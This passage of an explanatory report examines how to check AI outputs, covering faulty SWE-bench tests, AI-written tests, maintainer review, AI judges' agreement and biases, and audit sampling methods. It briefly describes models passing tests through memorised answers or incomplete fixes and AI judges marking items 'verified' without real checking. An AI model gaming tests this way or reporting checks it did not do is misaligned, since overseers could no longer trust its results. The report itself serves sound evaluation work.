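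Targeting unexecuted lines added eight tasks, and targeting wrong patches added another 53. This comparison slightly understates the value of coverage, because the first set of tests may already have run most of the relevant lines. But it is consistent with Just and colleagues' finding that coverage predicts the detection of real faults less well than the mutation score does. A team that sets a coverage target for AI-written tests should expect tests that run every line, which a model can achieve without checking any results.

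### Right patches that fail

Strengthening a test can make it reject right answers. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests too closely tied to the official fix. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest when it displayed binary data. The official fix also cut the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required the text to be no longer than that. The issue had nothing to do with length, and the same display function normally allows 240 characters.

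Yu and colleagues corrected or removed these tests before calculating the results above. If they leave out the 53 tasks instead, there are 1,683 rejected patches (15.2%) rather than 2,184. The conclusion that many wrong patches pass therefore doesn't depend on the corrected tests, though the exact share does.

They describe 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, as the rate at which their method wrongly rejects valid patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) objects that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A faulty test might reject every alternative fix or hardly any. Measuring the share of correct patches rejected would require a set of patches that someone had found to be correct without using the tests.

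The original tests have the same problem. In its audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the issue description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular fix. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a patch without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the issue did not describe. For example, one original fix addressed three separate issues in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

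The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. A strong model had trouble with these tasks, so unfair tests are bound to be more common among them than among the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

A model can pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing that task was as much evidence of familiarity with later versions of Django as of programming skill.

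Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched whole benchmarks for overly strict tests. Two models from different companies read each issue and its tests and judged whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. A task was flagged as too strict only if both models judged that one would. The pair flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be too strict and 4% of those it had shown to be fair. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind.

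Aggarwal and Hu next had a model loosen the strict tests in Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. This time 61% passed, though some of these were surely wrong patches that passed only because the test was weaker. To gauge this effect, they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. They inspected some of those patches from five tasks, and in four of the tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of right patches among the failures. If all of the newly passing patches were right, each of the top 30 submissions would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks.

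Loosening the tests would raise scores by up to 12 points, while tightening them lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The two errors affect different patches, so even if they cancelled out in an agent's score, the benchmark would still misidentify which tasks the agent had solved.

Zhang and colleagues looked for both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers use to train coding models. They counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. To show that a test was too strict, they needed a different fix that followed the issue but failed the test. To show that a passing patch was wrong, they needed a case where it changed behaviour that the old code and the official fix shared. By these standards, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected a correct fix, and 26% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong.

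Zhang and colleagues counted wrong patches only on the tasks left after the search for strict tests, so removing the strict tests had not removed the loose ones. The 26% may be somewhat too high. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without knowing the verdicts, and one judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12. The figure may also be too low, because the method can't detect a patch that fixes too little.

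The next table shows both errors. For the first two benchmarks, the figures on strict tests come from Aggarwal and Hu, and the figures on wrong patches come from Yu, Cao and colleagues.

| Collection | Tasks with tests that are too strict | Tasks where a wrong patch passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 35% | 65% |
| SWE-Gym | 55% | 52% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The more patches researchers collect for a task, the more likely they are to find a wrong one that passes. The 65% comes from a sample of 150 tasks that at least one agent had solved. Yu and colleagues report a full manual search for unfair new tests only for Verified. But both errors are common in all three collections.

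### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is hard to explain if 30% of the tasks were impossible. So "broken" evidently includes tasks that a model can pass by guessing a hidden requirement, remembering it, or submitting an incomplete fix.

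The audit found four main kinds of fault:

- The tests are too strict and require details that the task description doesn't specify.
- The description leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass.
- The description is misleading and points towards behaviour that the tests reject.

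An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the same tasks. The agent-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken (27.4%), and the engineers flagged 249 (34.1%).

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that cover too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI regards the agents' labels as conservative, partly because the engineers more often gave one task several labels. False acceptances may also be harder to notice than false rejections. The filter relied partly on records of failures, so some loose tests may never have reached either group for review. Both percentages are far below the 65% in the table, but that figure counts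 every task where at least one wrong patch passed, while OpenAI counted only tasks it considered broken.

An organisation that uses AI agents to audit its own tests could run into the same problem. It should have people review some of the tasks that the agents don't flag, and should give them both patches that passed and patches that failed.

### What maintainers would merge

Researchers can check a test suite against a person's verdict instead of against more tests. Open-source projects accept a patch when a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the code, agrees to merge it. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches much as they would in their normal work. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each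 patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. The researchers therefore treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided all acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. After this adjustment, the five models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower before it.

The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for three main reasons. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two mean that the tests accepted wrong code. Maintainers also consider whether other people can easily read and maintain the code, so the 24 points measure the gap between passing the tests and being acceptable to merge unchanged, rather than how many wrong patches pass.

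The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that had already been merged, so their reviews are a noisy standard. They had no access to the usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and different maintainers may want different things. One review per patch isn't enough to separate these causes. The results are still informative, because noise that affects human and AI patches equally can't explain why maintainers accepted fewer of the AI patches. If AI patches that pass the tests were as good as merged human patches, maintainers should have accepted about 68% of them too, but they accepted between a third and a half, depending on the model. The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, but even 55% is higher than the rate for the AI patches.

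The size of the gap is less certain. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share *a* of the bad patches, and a share *m* of all patches, then the share that is truly good is

(*m* − *a*) / (0.68 − *a*)

With *m* at 34%, the answer is 50% if *a* is zero and 41% if *a* is 10%. If *a* stays at zero, changing the 0.68 to 0.55 gives 62%, and changing it to 0.81 gives 42%. The study supports the conclusion that tests overstate how much AI code is ready to merge, but not a precise figure. It also can't show that any particular patch was bad, since that patch might have had a stricter reviewer than others did.

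The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human patches had already been through review, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found a wrongful rejection in only one task. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the tasks in the same benchmark, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and maintainers who reject a third of good human patches would also reject some good AI patches. Unfair tests also cause a larger share of failures as models improve, because weak models fail mostly on wrong patches, while better models solve the fair tasks. Aggarwal and Hu found strict tests in 85% of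 the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but in only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

### Accepting every right solution and no wrong one

A perfect test would pass exactly the programs that do what the user asked. To avoid rejecting correct programs, the tests must require nothing beyond the request and the project's existing conventions. A programmer can check this by asking where each requirement comes from. If one comes only from the official fix, the programmer can remove it from the test or add it to the request. Zhang and colleagues mostly added the missing requirements to the requests. A small model that made eight attempts at each repaired task then succeeded on an average of 2.1 more attempts per task. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

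Sometimes the correct behaviour isn't clear from the request. Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests but behaved differently from the official fix in some situation. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, but could not decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what should happen. In one case, it was unclear whether part of a chart should still be accessible after a user saves the chart and loads it again. More testing can't answer that, so either somebody has to ask the user or the test has to accept both behaviours.

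A finite set of tests can't reject every wrong program, because a program could store the right answer for each tested input and fail on everything else. A practical substitute is to collect wrong programs and make sure the tests catch them. For the function that removes duplicate names, this means adding "Ann, Bob, Ann" as an input once somebody thinks of the faulty version. The test should also sort the returned names before comparing them with "Ann, Bob", which allows any order but still catches duplicates.

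The tests then need to run on correct programs too, preferably by different authors. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for tests that AI agents had written for 619 tasks, using an average of 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones per task. The usual standard is that tests fail on the old code and pass on the official fix. The strongest agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests that met this standard in 59% of tasks, but its tests accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one in only 9%.

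On average, those tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74% of the wrong patches and accepted 76% of the right ones. If half of all patches were wrong, about 19% of those that passed the first agent's tests would be wrong, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.8's tests. The first agent's tests would be better for a program where errors are dangerous and new patches are easy to produce. But someone who measured only the rejection of wrong patches would not notice that these tests also reject half of the right patches.

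Lu and colleagues used the official tests to decide which patches were right. They excluded tasks whose official tests looked weak or unfair, but some problems remained. In one task, the official tests checked the order of a list of network addresses, which the issue didn't mention, and the AI-written tests lost marks for not checking it. The AI-written tests also required something the issue didn't mention, an error message for an empty setting.

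## Whether a completed checklist shows that anyone checked

A detection rate describes what a check catches when somebody carries it out. Suppose the hospital adds a better item to its checklist, "the cited study supports the main recommendation", and by the end of the month its reviewers have ticked that box on all 2,000 forms. The ticks don't show whether the reviewers opened the studies.

### Following a procedure and getting the right answer

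Auditors test for these two possibilities separately. They use a *test of controls* to check whether staff applied a procedure as the company prescribed, for example whether a manager approved each payment. They use a *substantive test* to check whether the recorded figure is right. The results can differ. PCAOB gives the example of a payment that shows no sign of the required approval but is proper and correctly recorded. A given rate of missed approvals therefore ordinarily produces a lower rate of wrong figures. A manager can also approve a payment for the wrong amount.

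A tick is fairly weak evidence for a test of controls, because it comes from the person whose work is in question. To get substantive evidence, someone else has to redo the work on a few items, which auditors call *reperformance*. At the hospital, an expert could draw 30 ticked briefings at random, open each cited study without seeing the reviewer's notes, and decide whether it supports the recommendation. If the expert decides that six recommendations are unsupported, then a fifth of the sample lacks support even though the reviewers completed the item on every form.

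The PCAOB lets auditors use one sample for both tests, as long as they evaluate the two results separately. The hospital could do this by checking its computer logs to see whether the reviewers opened the six studies. If they did, the item may be unclear or too hard for them, but if they didn't, rewording it will not help.

A correct tick is weak evidence that the reviewer looked. If nine in ten briefings are sound, a reviewer who ticks every box without reading will be right on about 27 of 30 briefings. The hospital can learn more from a few briefings that nobody could honestly tick. If a briefing's main citation leads to a blank page, for example, a reviewer who ticks it can't have read the study.

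### Surgical checklists on paper and on video

Surgery provides the best evidence on how far a completed form can differ from the work it records. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items that the operating team goes through together, such as confirming the patient's identity. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that after eight hospitals introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

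Hospitals around the world adopted the list. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to the halving in the first study.

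The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health objected in an editorial that such high self-reported compliance was unlikely, as summarized in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Other critics said that three months was too short and that Ontario had required no formal team training.

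Urbach and colleagues suggested that staff might not have followed the checklist properly. They cited a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist but did not fall among the others. However, a team is more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding to death, so much of that difference is probably due to which patients got the full list.

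The list may also work less well than the 2009 results suggested. That study had no control group, and its staff knew that researchers were watching. The Ontario data can't show which explanation is right, because the only evidence that staff carried out the checks came from the hospitals. If the paperwork looks the same either way, a disappointing result could mean that the checks don't work or that staff neglected them.

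Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, had better evidence of what staff did. They watched video of 45 operations in one Danish operating room and compared it with the local 28-item version of the checklist, which a nurse had filled in on the computer.

| Item | Done on video | Recorded as done |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patient's identity, before the anaesthetic | 100% | 87% |
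| Site of the operation, before the anaesthetic | 47% | 100% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |
| Introduction of the team | 7% | 96% |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 42% | 100% |
| **Average over all items** | **47%** | **89%** |

Nurses also failed to tick the identity check in six operations where the team had made it, so the record was wrong in both directions. The overall gap overstates how much work staff left undone, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the prescribed moment. Staff had tested the anaesthesia machine, but usually without announcing it. They had counted the sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early to meet the rule. An unannounced machine test still protects the patient, but an early count can miss a sponge that somebody uses afterwards.

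In the records of 31 operations, the nurse had ticked nearly every item in the first phase, including the display of all essential images. In the other 14, nobody had ticked that item. On video, the team covered it in only one of the 45 operations. Ticks that come all together or not at all suggest that someone filled in the block without considering each item. The hospital committee can look for the same pattern with little effort, for instance by finding reviewers whose forms are all identical or who finish eight items in 20 seconds.

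One operating room is little evidence for a general rate, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) is based on 854 direct observations from ten hospitals in a state where hospitals had reported that the checklist was standard practice. Compliance fell short, and it differed between surgical specialties.

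An AI judge that returns "verified" for each item leaves a record much like the nurse's. The log of what the judge opened, searched for and ran is the closest equivalent to the video. A reader can tell from the log whether the judge opened the dressing study, but not whether it compared the study with the claim.

### Reviewers who do the work and still miss errors

Most experts who review manuscripts for scientific journals surely read them, so planting errors in a manuscript shows how many a conscientious reader catches. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) describes an experiment that sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who replied found two on average.

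Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* with about 600 reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference.

These averages probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. Even so, reviewers who were doing the job missed most of the planted errors. The expert who redoes 30 briefings will miss some too, so the six unsupported recommendations are probably an undercount. If a test with planted errors showed that this expert catches three quarters of such cases, the best estimate would be eight.

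The expert only has to compare one claim with one study, which should be easier than reviewing a whole manuscript for anything that might be wrong. The peer-review trials did not test that difference, so the hospital should measure how often its expert catches errors using its own checklist item.

### Two judges who agree for the wrong reason

A natural way to test a reviewer or an AI judge is to have another one repeat the work and see how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of briefings at random, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

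*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to physical risks, uses the same definition. Chance agreement depends only on how often each judge gives each verdict.

Suppose two AI judges review the same 100 briefings.

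| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Judge A passes** | 45 | 5 |
| **Judge A fails** | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 90. Each passes half of the briefings, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Most researchers would call these judges reliable.

Now suppose that both judges mostly pass long, confident briefings and fail short, cautious ones, and that length and tone are unrelated to truth. The main claim is then false in one-fifth of the briefings each judge passes and one-fifth of those it fails. Each judge passes 40 true briefings and 10 false ones, and fails the same number of each. An expert with the right answers would pass all 80 true briefings and fail the other 20. Judge A agrees with the expert on the 40 true briefings it passes and the 10 false ones it fails, or 50 in all. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5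 × 0.2 = 0.5, so kappa is 0. The judges' near-perfect agreement with each other therefore doesn't show that they can tell true briefings from false ones. The hospital could detect this problem with the paired test, using copies that make the same claims but are longer or more confident.

This is the difference between reliability and validity, which real judges can show less starkly. In *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether chat assistants are alert to time-sensitive dangers, two automated judges agreed on 952 of 986 labels, a kappa of 0.93, which the paper describes only as consistency between judges. On a different and much larger set of labels, one human annotator's agreement with the recorded labels had a kappa of 0.53. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the judges because the sets differ, and a single annotator is a weak standard. Still, 0.53 is more relevant to deciding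 whether to trust the labels.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when defects are rare. If two judges both pass 90 briefings, both fail two, and disagree on the remaining eight, with each judge failing four of them, they agree 92% of the time but have a kappa of only 0.29. A hospital should therefore also compute the rate of false acceptances. *EmbodiSafety* computed this rate against labels that two experts had decided together. In one part of the test, 51 of 100 responses were failures, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed three of these (5.9%).

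Judges can also share biases unrelated to length. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals experts would prefer. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Running each comparison in both orders is an easy way to detect this bias. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions included a request to researchers not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Removing an irrelevant feature may therefore work better than telling a judge to ignore it.

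Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they have the same bias. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which has several evaluators grade attempts at 82 unsolved questions in mathematics and physics, acknowledges that they may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they wrongly accept or reject a solution. It recommends formal proofs and reproduced calculations as further support. These help because they check a solution by a different method from another reader's opinion, which is what Campbell and Fiske asked for.

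### When experts disagree or the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer, but nobody does in TASTE. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that a model had written, and the "right" answer for each of the 92 pairs is one researcher's preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of these preferences, narrowly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would match 77%. With a chance rate of 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.20 and 0.54.

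The 77% applies only to pairs on which the experts were unusually likely to agree. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if the researcher felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. If a hospital had used those first opinions as its reference standard, it would have been grading its judge against nearly random judgments.

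Discussion alone did not increase overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, slightly lower than before. Agreement rose only where the researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and with 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, this rise could be due to chance. The recorded discussions suggest why. In 23% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or both researchers found it confusing, which a conversation can fix. In another 44%, the researchers expected different experimental results or placed different value on importance, practicality and novelty, and talking may not change either researcher's mind. When a disagreement is about values, the committee needs to decide what it wants before any check can test for it.

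Even when a problem has a right answer, as in physics, the answer key can be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but going back to the experts revealed subtle errors in their solutions. Once the experts corrected these, the model's answer proved right in every such case. Two questions also left a convention unstated, so the key had to allow for more than one answer.

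*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined six benchmarks, three of which took their questions from public sources. On those three, they examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. The other 148 came from a flawed question, a wrong key or a faulty grading program. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the grading program awarded no marks because the key gave the same number as √6*P*/18.

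Those 152 cases came from questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they don't show how often the keys were wrong overall. An auditor who looks only at failures can also find right answers that the grader rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. On another of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, partly because the physicists kept only 116 of the benchmark's 202 questions.

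Like unfair tests of code, wrong answer keys cause a larger share of the apparent failures as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on five of 100 problems, and the model makes its mistakes only on other problems. If the model gets 30 wrong, its answers will differ from the key on 35 problems, and the key will be wrong on five of those, or 14%. If it gets only one wrong, its answers will differ on six, and the key will be wrong on five of them. An organisation with a strong AI system should therefore have somebody rework the problem whenever the system's answer differs from the key. It should also have a few problems reworked where the two agree, because both may contain the same error. This is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal, as in TheoPhysEval, but much more likely when it is yes or no.

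### Wording an item

Much of the trouble with ticks starts with the item. "The evidence is appropriate and correctly cited" is easy to tick without opening anything, and two careful reviewers could give different answers because they had different things in mind. The hospital could replace it with an item such as this one:

> Did the study cited for the main recommendation compare similar patients with and without the treatment? Answer yes, no or cannot judge. Copy the passage that describes the comparison. If no, state how the groups differed.

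**Each checklist item should ask about one condition.** "Appropriate and correctly cited" contains at least two, so an author whose briefing fails that item can't tell what to correct, and a reviewer may tick it after checking only the easier half. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest useful unit as a proposition that the evaluator can answer with yes or no. The survey cites theory and experiments in which separate checklist items worked better than models that give an output a single overall score, though this is indirect evidence for human reviewers. Alharbi's test of AI peer review also supports specific items, because the models caught nearly twice as many planted errors when the prompt told them what to cross-check. More items also mean more false rejections, so the hospital shouldn't automatically reject a briefing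 that fails one.

**A checklist item can require a quoted passage.** A reviewer can tick a box without opening the study, but has to open it to copy a passage. A program can confirm that the passage occurs in the study, which is a quick test of controls. An expert can then judge the passage in a minute or two, which makes reperformance practical on many more briefings. The item has to ask for the right passage. The dressing study contains a genuine sentence saying that infections were lower where staff used the dressing, and a judge that quotes it will appear to have verified the recommendation. The difference in nurse numbers is in the description of the wards, so the item asks how the study compared its groups. Kumar and colleagues found good evidence that judges do better with the source in front of them, but this is not direct evidence that making them quote it improves their verdicts.

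A judge should have to give a reason when it fails an output, because a bare "no" can be right by accident, as many of one model's rejections were in Mahmud's study of circuit designs. Reasons also help the hospital see what a judge responds to. Baig and colleagues asked models for about 100 words of justification and learned from these that the original question was driving many of the verdicts. A stated reason may not be the real cause of a verdict, so a suspicion based on one still needs a paired test. In that study, hiding the question from the models served as the paired test.

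**The checklist should allow "cannot judge" as an answer.** A reviewer without access to the study can only guess yes or no, and most will probably guess yes, since that lets the briefing through and ends the task. The TASTE results suggest that people have some idea of when their verdicts are unreliable. After discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of others 68% of the time when they reported strong confidence, and less than half the time when they reported medium or weak confidence. But they reported strong confidence in only 65 of 353 comparisons, so a hospital that relied only on confident verdicts might have few left.

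"Cannot judge" must not count as a pass. When auditors testing a control can't examine an item in their sample, the PCAOB tells them to consider why and ordinarily to treat it as a departure from the procedure. The hospital could send briefings marked "cannot judge" to an expert, or ask the AI system for a source the reviewer can open. It should also count how often each reviewer uses the option. A reviewer who never chooses it in 500 briefings, when a fair number of the cited studies are behind a paywall, is probably not opening the studies.

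## Which outputs to examine, how many, and what the sample cannot show

An expert who redoes the hospital's reviews can read only a small fraction of 2,000 briefings a month. Auditors have the same problem with a company's records, and they first ask which list to sample from.

### The direction of a test

A company's recorded debts don't show the ones it left out, so the PCAOB tells auditors to look for omissions in a source that would contain them. For unrecorded sales, that could be the shipping documents. For unrecorded debts, it could be the payments the company made in the following months, since some may settle debts missing from the books.

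The hospital can have an expert pick a claim from a briefing and open the study it cites, which tests whether the claim has support. This would expose the wound-dressing claim but not an omitted trial. To test whether the briefing is complete, the expert needs to start from a list of relevant studies and look for each one in the briefing.

The list of relevant studies has to be independent of the briefing. If a librarian asks the AI system that wrote the briefing for this list, its answer will probably omit the same trial. A librarian who hasn't seen the briefing could instead search medical databases and trial registries, though this search will still miss a trial that nobody registered or published.

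Making such a list takes much longer than opening one study. The hospital could limit the work by having the librarian find only the largest trial on each topic, because leaving out that trial is most likely to reverse a recommendation.

### Sampling risk and nonsampling risk

*Sampling risk* is the chance that the sample contains proportionately more or fewer errors than the whole. *Nonsampling risk* covers every other reason for a wrong conclusion. In the PCAOB's examples, an auditor may use an unsuitable procedure, such as looking for unrecorded debts among the recorded ones, or fail to recognise an error in a document. A bigger sample reduces only sampling risk.

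An amended version of the paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026, a date the PCAOB kept when it revised the related quality control standard in September 2026. PCAOB's *Release No. 2024-005* (2024) changes only the end of the paragraph's last sentence, so the example of the unrecorded debts stays the same. It replaces "a firm's audit practice" with "a firm's audit" and removes a reference to a rescinded standard.

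The amended paragraph also keeps the claim that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That seems too optimistic for AI outputs, because the medical reviewers in the planted-error experiments missed most of the errors. The hospital has to measure how many errors its expert misses and allow for them in the sample size.

Before choosing a sample size, the committee has to set a *tolerable rate*, the highest defect rate it would accept. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor relies on the sample alone, and 10% or more if there is other evidence. Those rates are for missed procedures, many of which do no damage to the accounts. The hospital is counting false claims, and a 5% rate would mean accepting 100 false briefings a month, so it has reason to be stricter.

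The maximum acceptable failure rate can vary with the risk. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a separate maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests for each class of risk, on the grounds that a system for credit decisions and an internal search tool shouldn't have the same limit. The committee might likewise set a maximum of 1% for briefings about drugs and 5% for those about waiting-room furniture.

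### How many outputs to examine

If a share *p* of the briefings is false, a briefing drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* briefings in a random sample are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants this to be at most 5% when *p* is at the tolerable rate, so that a clean sample would be unlikely if the month were that bad:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

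*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerable rate of 5%, this is 58.4, so the hospital needs 59 clean briefings. For 1%, it needs 299. Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives nearly the same answers.

Auditors use these numbers in practice. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 60 items with no deviations may support a tolerable rate of 5%. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large firms and found that their usual settings for testing controls lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. The smallest sample corresponds to 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 10%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people still understand research that AI systems produce. It calculates that if a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one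 failure. That is enough to detect a widespread problem, but at a failure rate of 5%, all 17 audits would quite likely be clean.

The total number of briefings in the month hardly affects the required sample sizes. For 2,000 briefings, they are 58 and 277 instead of 59 and 299, and for 200,000 they are 59 and 298. Only a very small total makes much difference. A clinic with 40 briefings, two of them false, would have to read 31 to have a 95% chance of finding a false one.

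Veterinarians use the same formula to show that a herd or country is free of an infection. In a review of these methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. As with a passed briefing, the chance that a herd with clean results is free of infection depends on how common infection was to begin with.

The same reasoning applies to a whole month of briefings. Suppose 5% of briefings are false in a bad month and none are false in any other month. If half of all months are bad, a month with no false briefings in a sample of 59 has about a 5% chance of being bad. If nine months in ten are bad, the chance is 30%. A supplier with a poor record therefore needs a larger clean sample to earn the same trust.

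### When the sample contains a defect

Requiring a sample to contain no false briefings leads to many wrong rejections. If only 1% of the briefings are false, a sample of 59 will still contain at least one false briefing 45% of the time. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European guide to monitoring animal diseases, warns that if all results are negative, the disease is probably rarer than the chosen threshold, but one positive result doesn't show that it is more common than that.

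The hospital can accept a month despite finding one or two false briefings in the sample if it reads more briefings. Each plan in this table has at most a 5% chance of accepting a month in which 5% of the briefings are false.

| False briefings allowed in the sample | Briefings to read | Chance of rejecting a month with 1% false |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |

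With one failure allowed, the hospital adds the probability of no failures to the probability of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

At *p* = 5%, the smallest *n* that satisfies this is 93.

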